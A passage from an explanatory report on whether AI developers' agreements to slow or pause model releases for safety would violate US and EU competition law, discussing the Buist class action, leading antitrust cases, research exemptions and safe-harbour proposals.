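The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they paid for a stream of improvements that the companies agreed to slow. The price stayed the same, whereas in most antitrust suits the plaintiffs point to a price that rose. Levine reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge". In economic terms, it is a loss of consumer surplus, like the loss from a delayed release described in the first section.

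Suppose a developer would have released a stronger model every four months, and each is worth an extra $3 a month to a subscriber. Over a year, the first upgrade is worth $24 and the second $12, for a total of $36. If an agreement stretches the interval to six months, the subscriber gets one upgrade, worth $18, and so loses $18. For 10 million subscribers, the loss is $180 million, and triple damages would be $540 million. American law allows plaintiffs to collect the whole amount from any one of the companies in the agreement.

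This amount depends on what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. If competing developers had charged an extra $1 a month to pay for faster progress, the loss would be only $6. A court would also have to separate the effect of an agreement from the delays each company chose on its own.

The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected any product by the time they sued. That seriously weakens their damages claim, because the Clayton Act compensates only people whom a violation has already injured. It matters less for the court order they seek, which requires only a threatened loss. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. Anthropic's postponed training run could eventually become evidence of delay, but the plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement caused the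 postponement.

### The case up to December

The defendants' responses to the complaint were due on 14 and 15 October, according to Levine. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other three companies and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Koenig (2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case.

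Under the order, SpaceXAI remains a defendant alongside companies against which the plaintiffs have more evidence. A severance ruling is procedural, so it does not show whether the companies agreed to anything. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was set for 23 December.

In September, a California federal judge refused to send a dispute between ChatGPT users and Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed the users' antitrust claim (Dreid, 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The case concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing, so it does not show whether a slowdown is legal.

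In a suit with the opposite aim, four non-profit groups asked a California state court in November to stop the same companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, from developing or releasing new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups argue that the companies violate the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's computers. If the groups won, all five companies would have to stop because of a court order rather than an agreement among themselves.

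### Whether a court would consider the benefits

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court must then decide how closely to examine it. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must show that the agreement harmed competition, the defendants may then show that it had competitive benefits, and the plaintiffs may answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

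Agreements among competitors to supply less, or later, than competition would produce are called output restraints, and they are normally per se illegal. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed pacing agreements, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown this way. The firm considers a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much easier to defend.

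Good motives do not exempt an agreement among competitors from the per se rule. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would give defendants better representation, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

But a slowdown does not fit the category perfectly. Developers could sell as much access to existing models as before while improving them more slowly, and courts usually reserve the per se rule for restraints they know well. The smog case might have set a precedent on agreements to hold back innovation, but the carmakers settled. A court might therefore apply the rule of reason to a limit on development. It would have less reason to do so if developers jointly delayed finished models, because that withholds a product from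 customers.

Even under the rule of reason, courts mainly count benefits to competition and to customers in the market. In the earlier example, a three-month delay with a 20% improvement in quality left users 24 units worse off and outsiders 120 units better off. The delay was good for society as a whole, but the developers could still lose in court because most of the benefit went to people who were not their customers.

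### The engineers who said that competition was unsafe

The leading case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design dangerous structures.

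The Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The trial court had not decided whether competitive bidding made structures less safe, because it considered the question irrelevant, and the Supreme Court agreed. It reasoned that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law.

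An agreement on pace is open to the same objection. The case for it is that developers competing at full speed will neglect safety, much as the society feared that engineers competing on price would. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. The second reason does not distinguish AI very well, since a collapsing bridge or a defective aircraft also kills people who never hired the engineer or bought the plane. Developers would have to persuade a court that the size of the danger justifies an exception the Supreme Court refused to make.

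The decision is less of an obstacle to a safety standard. The engineers could have required every bridge to bear a certain load and still competed on fees. An AI threshold can likewise specify what a safe model must do while each developer chooses its own price and release date. The Court accepted that some professional rules can promote competition. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to technical standards, and a standard that makes customers trust AI more could increase sales.

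Calling an agreement a safety standard would not protect it if it worked by slowing developers down. If developers chose a test because they knew nobody could pass it for a year, the plaintiffs could describe it as an agreement to wait. A standard that one developer could meet early by doing better safety work would be easier to defend.

Sharing test results does not by itself restrict anyone, but it creates antitrust risk when the results reveal competitively sensitive information. Rivals may learn from a report on an unreleased model how capable it is and when it will be ready, whereas a report that a method for detecting deception works reveals nothing about the next product. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. An outside evaluator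 could reduce the risk by telling developers about a danger and its remedy without disclosing a rival's release plans.

Felstead applies the same reasoning to coordinated pausing after a failed test. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because the companies have no agreement. If they sign a contract to pause together, the risk of per se treatment is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

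The features that keep developers from breaking a pause also make the agreement easier to prove in court. The first section described one such feature, a deposit that a developer would lose by releasing early. A written deposit contract would show plaintiffs the parties, the terms and the penalty.

### The research statute and the missing guidelines

American law gives some protection to joint safety work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss. In the subscription example, that would cut the potential damages from $540 million to $180 million. Felstead thinks well-designed joint work on AI safety could qualify, since the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings.

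But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes promises by the partners to limit their other research. Two developers could therefore use the act to build a shared test for deception, but not to agree to train smaller models in the meantime.

A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to organisations that set standards, provided they are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if smaller developers and users had real influence over its decisions. A body run only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be less likely to qualify.

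In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

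Reinstating the old text would not help the largest developers much. Its general "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%. None of its safety zones covered agreements that were illegal per se. Felstead wants new guidelines that clarify when a pausing arrangement would fall under the rule of reason.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2020 it told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about their capacity to make Covid-19 antibody treatments. The drug companies wanted to increase supply, whereas developers seeking approval for a pause would be asking to reduce it, at least for a time.

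Guidelines and review letters show only what federal agencies intend to do. They do not prevent a subscriber from suing, so they would not have stopped *Buist*. State attorneys general can also make their own decisions.

### What a government can change

Companies may jointly ask a government for a law that restricts competition, because American courts treat such requests as political activity. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to this. If Congress then required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, developers that stopped would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but does not expect it soon.

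Informal support from officials protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price, and argued that federal officials had known about the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that this did not give them immunity, because Congress had set out a formal approval procedure and they had not used it. The White House accord would therefore not protect developers that used its standards meetings to agree on a limit to their pace, even though the president signed it.

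The Defense Production Act offers a more formal route. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies in response to a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow the required procedure a defence in antitrust cases. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A pacing agreement might qualify if officials found that advanced AI posed such a threat, but this is untested, and the agreement would need the support of a president who has rejected a slowdown.

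### The European route

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph allows an exemption for agreements that meet four conditions. In principle, even a serious restriction can qualify.

| Condition | Applied to a joint three-month delay |
|---|---|
| The agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress | Extra testing must make the models better or safer |
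| Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit | Users' gains must make up for the wait |
| The restriction is indispensable | Separate testing, or a standard without a common date, must not achieve the same result |
| Substantial competition remains | Developers must still compete, for example on price and capability |

Companies assess for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and must prove it if an authority objects. The third condition would probably be the hardest for a common release date to meet, because letting each developer release once it passes a test would restrict competition less. A developer might answer that no company would run the longer test unless its rivals promised to wait. It would need evidence for that claim, and the delays that Anthropic and OpenAI each chose independently in 2026 suggest that companies will wait without such a promise.

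European law counts benefits to a wider group of people than American law does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow companies to count a benefit to society when the product's users form a large part of the group that benefits. In the example of the three-month delay, if at least a fifth of the outsiders' gain went to people who also used the models, that share would offset the users' loss. Gains to people who did not use the models would not count.

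The guidelines also list conditions that make a shared sustainability standard unlikely to break the law. Any competitor must be able to join, and members must remain free to exceed the standard. Members may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires. Either their combined market share must be no more than 20%, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Whether AI safety counts as sustainability is untested. A minimum threshold could meet these conditions, while the AdBlue agreement, for which the Commission fined the carmakers, would have failed because it set a ceiling.

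European competition law has a separate exemption for joint research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the regulation's premise that consumers generally benefit when joint research brings better products sooner. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, and an agreement that limits output generally loses the exemption. Much like the American research statute, the exemption therefore makes joint safety research easier but does not cover a slowdown.

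### A safe harbour, and whom it would protect

Felstead proposes filling the American gap with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects conduct if it meets set conditions. Congress could amend the research statute to allow restrictions on output when developers can show that the restrictions reduce a specific risk. A newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability would trigger the restrictions, which would be public, temporary and open to review. The safe harbour would cover a pause after a failed test, but probably not a general agreement to develop AI more slowly.

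A narrower proposal would exempt only information sharing from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. Congress could add a similar exemption for information about dangers from frontier models, so that a developer could immediately warn its rivals about an unsafe capability. The case for this proposal is stronger because a warning can protect people without delaying any product.

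The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect the largest developers from competition as well as from lawsuits. If they chose the thresholds, they could favour tests that suited their own models or that smaller companies could not afford. Sacks and Gomez made similar complaints about safety rules in general, and an antitrust exemption would make the problem worse by depriving the companies that lost out of a legal remedy.

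Incumbents have used a safety standard this way before. In 1980 an American fire-safety association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Steel producers feared the competition and recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that the steel producers' campaign was not protected lobbying. If safety standards had full antitrust immunity, the plastic-pipe maker would have had no claim.

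Felstead shares some of this concern. He opposes a general exemption for AI developers and wants conditions that prevent them from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. As a compromise, a safe harbour for AI could follow the research statute, which reduces damages but still lets a court strike down a harmful agreement. The safe harbour could exclude agreements on prices or customers. An agency could approve each threshold, and any developer could take the test on equal terms.

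Even under these conditions, a pause could help the leading developers if it gave them time to make their models safe while a smaller company lost its only source of income. But it could also help smaller companies catch up, as long as it applied only to models above the dangerous threshold. An agency that reviewed each pause could check which was happening. Without a safe harbour, the companies might avoid useful cooperation or cooperate where nobody could examine it.

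The next table ranks possible arrangements from lowest to highest legal risk. The ranking is an estimate based on the rules above, and the details of an agreement could change its rank.

| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer slows down or tests alone | Lawful, even if rivals do the same | Lawful |
| Developers obey a law that requires a pause | Lawful, because the law replaces any private agreement | Lawful if the law leaves them no choice |
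| Developers jointly ask for such a law | Protected as political activity | Generally lawful if they do not also coordinate in the market |
| Developers share safety methods and tests of released models | Low risk, and the research statute may limit damages | Low risk |
| Developers adopt an open minimum standard that anyone may exceed | Fairly low risk under the rule of reason | Fairly low risk if it does not exclude competitors |
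| Developers share results from unreleased models | Moderate risk, lower if an evaluator removes commercial details | Moderate risk for the same reason |
| A shared auditor's failed test pauses every member | High risk, with some chance of the rule of reason | Needs an exemption and proof that the pause is indispensable |
| Developers set a common speed limit or limit on computing power | Very high risk without a new law | Very high risk, and hard to exempt |
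| Developers set a common release date or waiting period | Very high risk, as a direct restraint on output | Very high risk, since a test without a date restricts less |
| Developers agree on prices or agree not to exceed a safety standard | Highest risk, with no convincing safety defence | Highest risk, as the carmakers' fines show |
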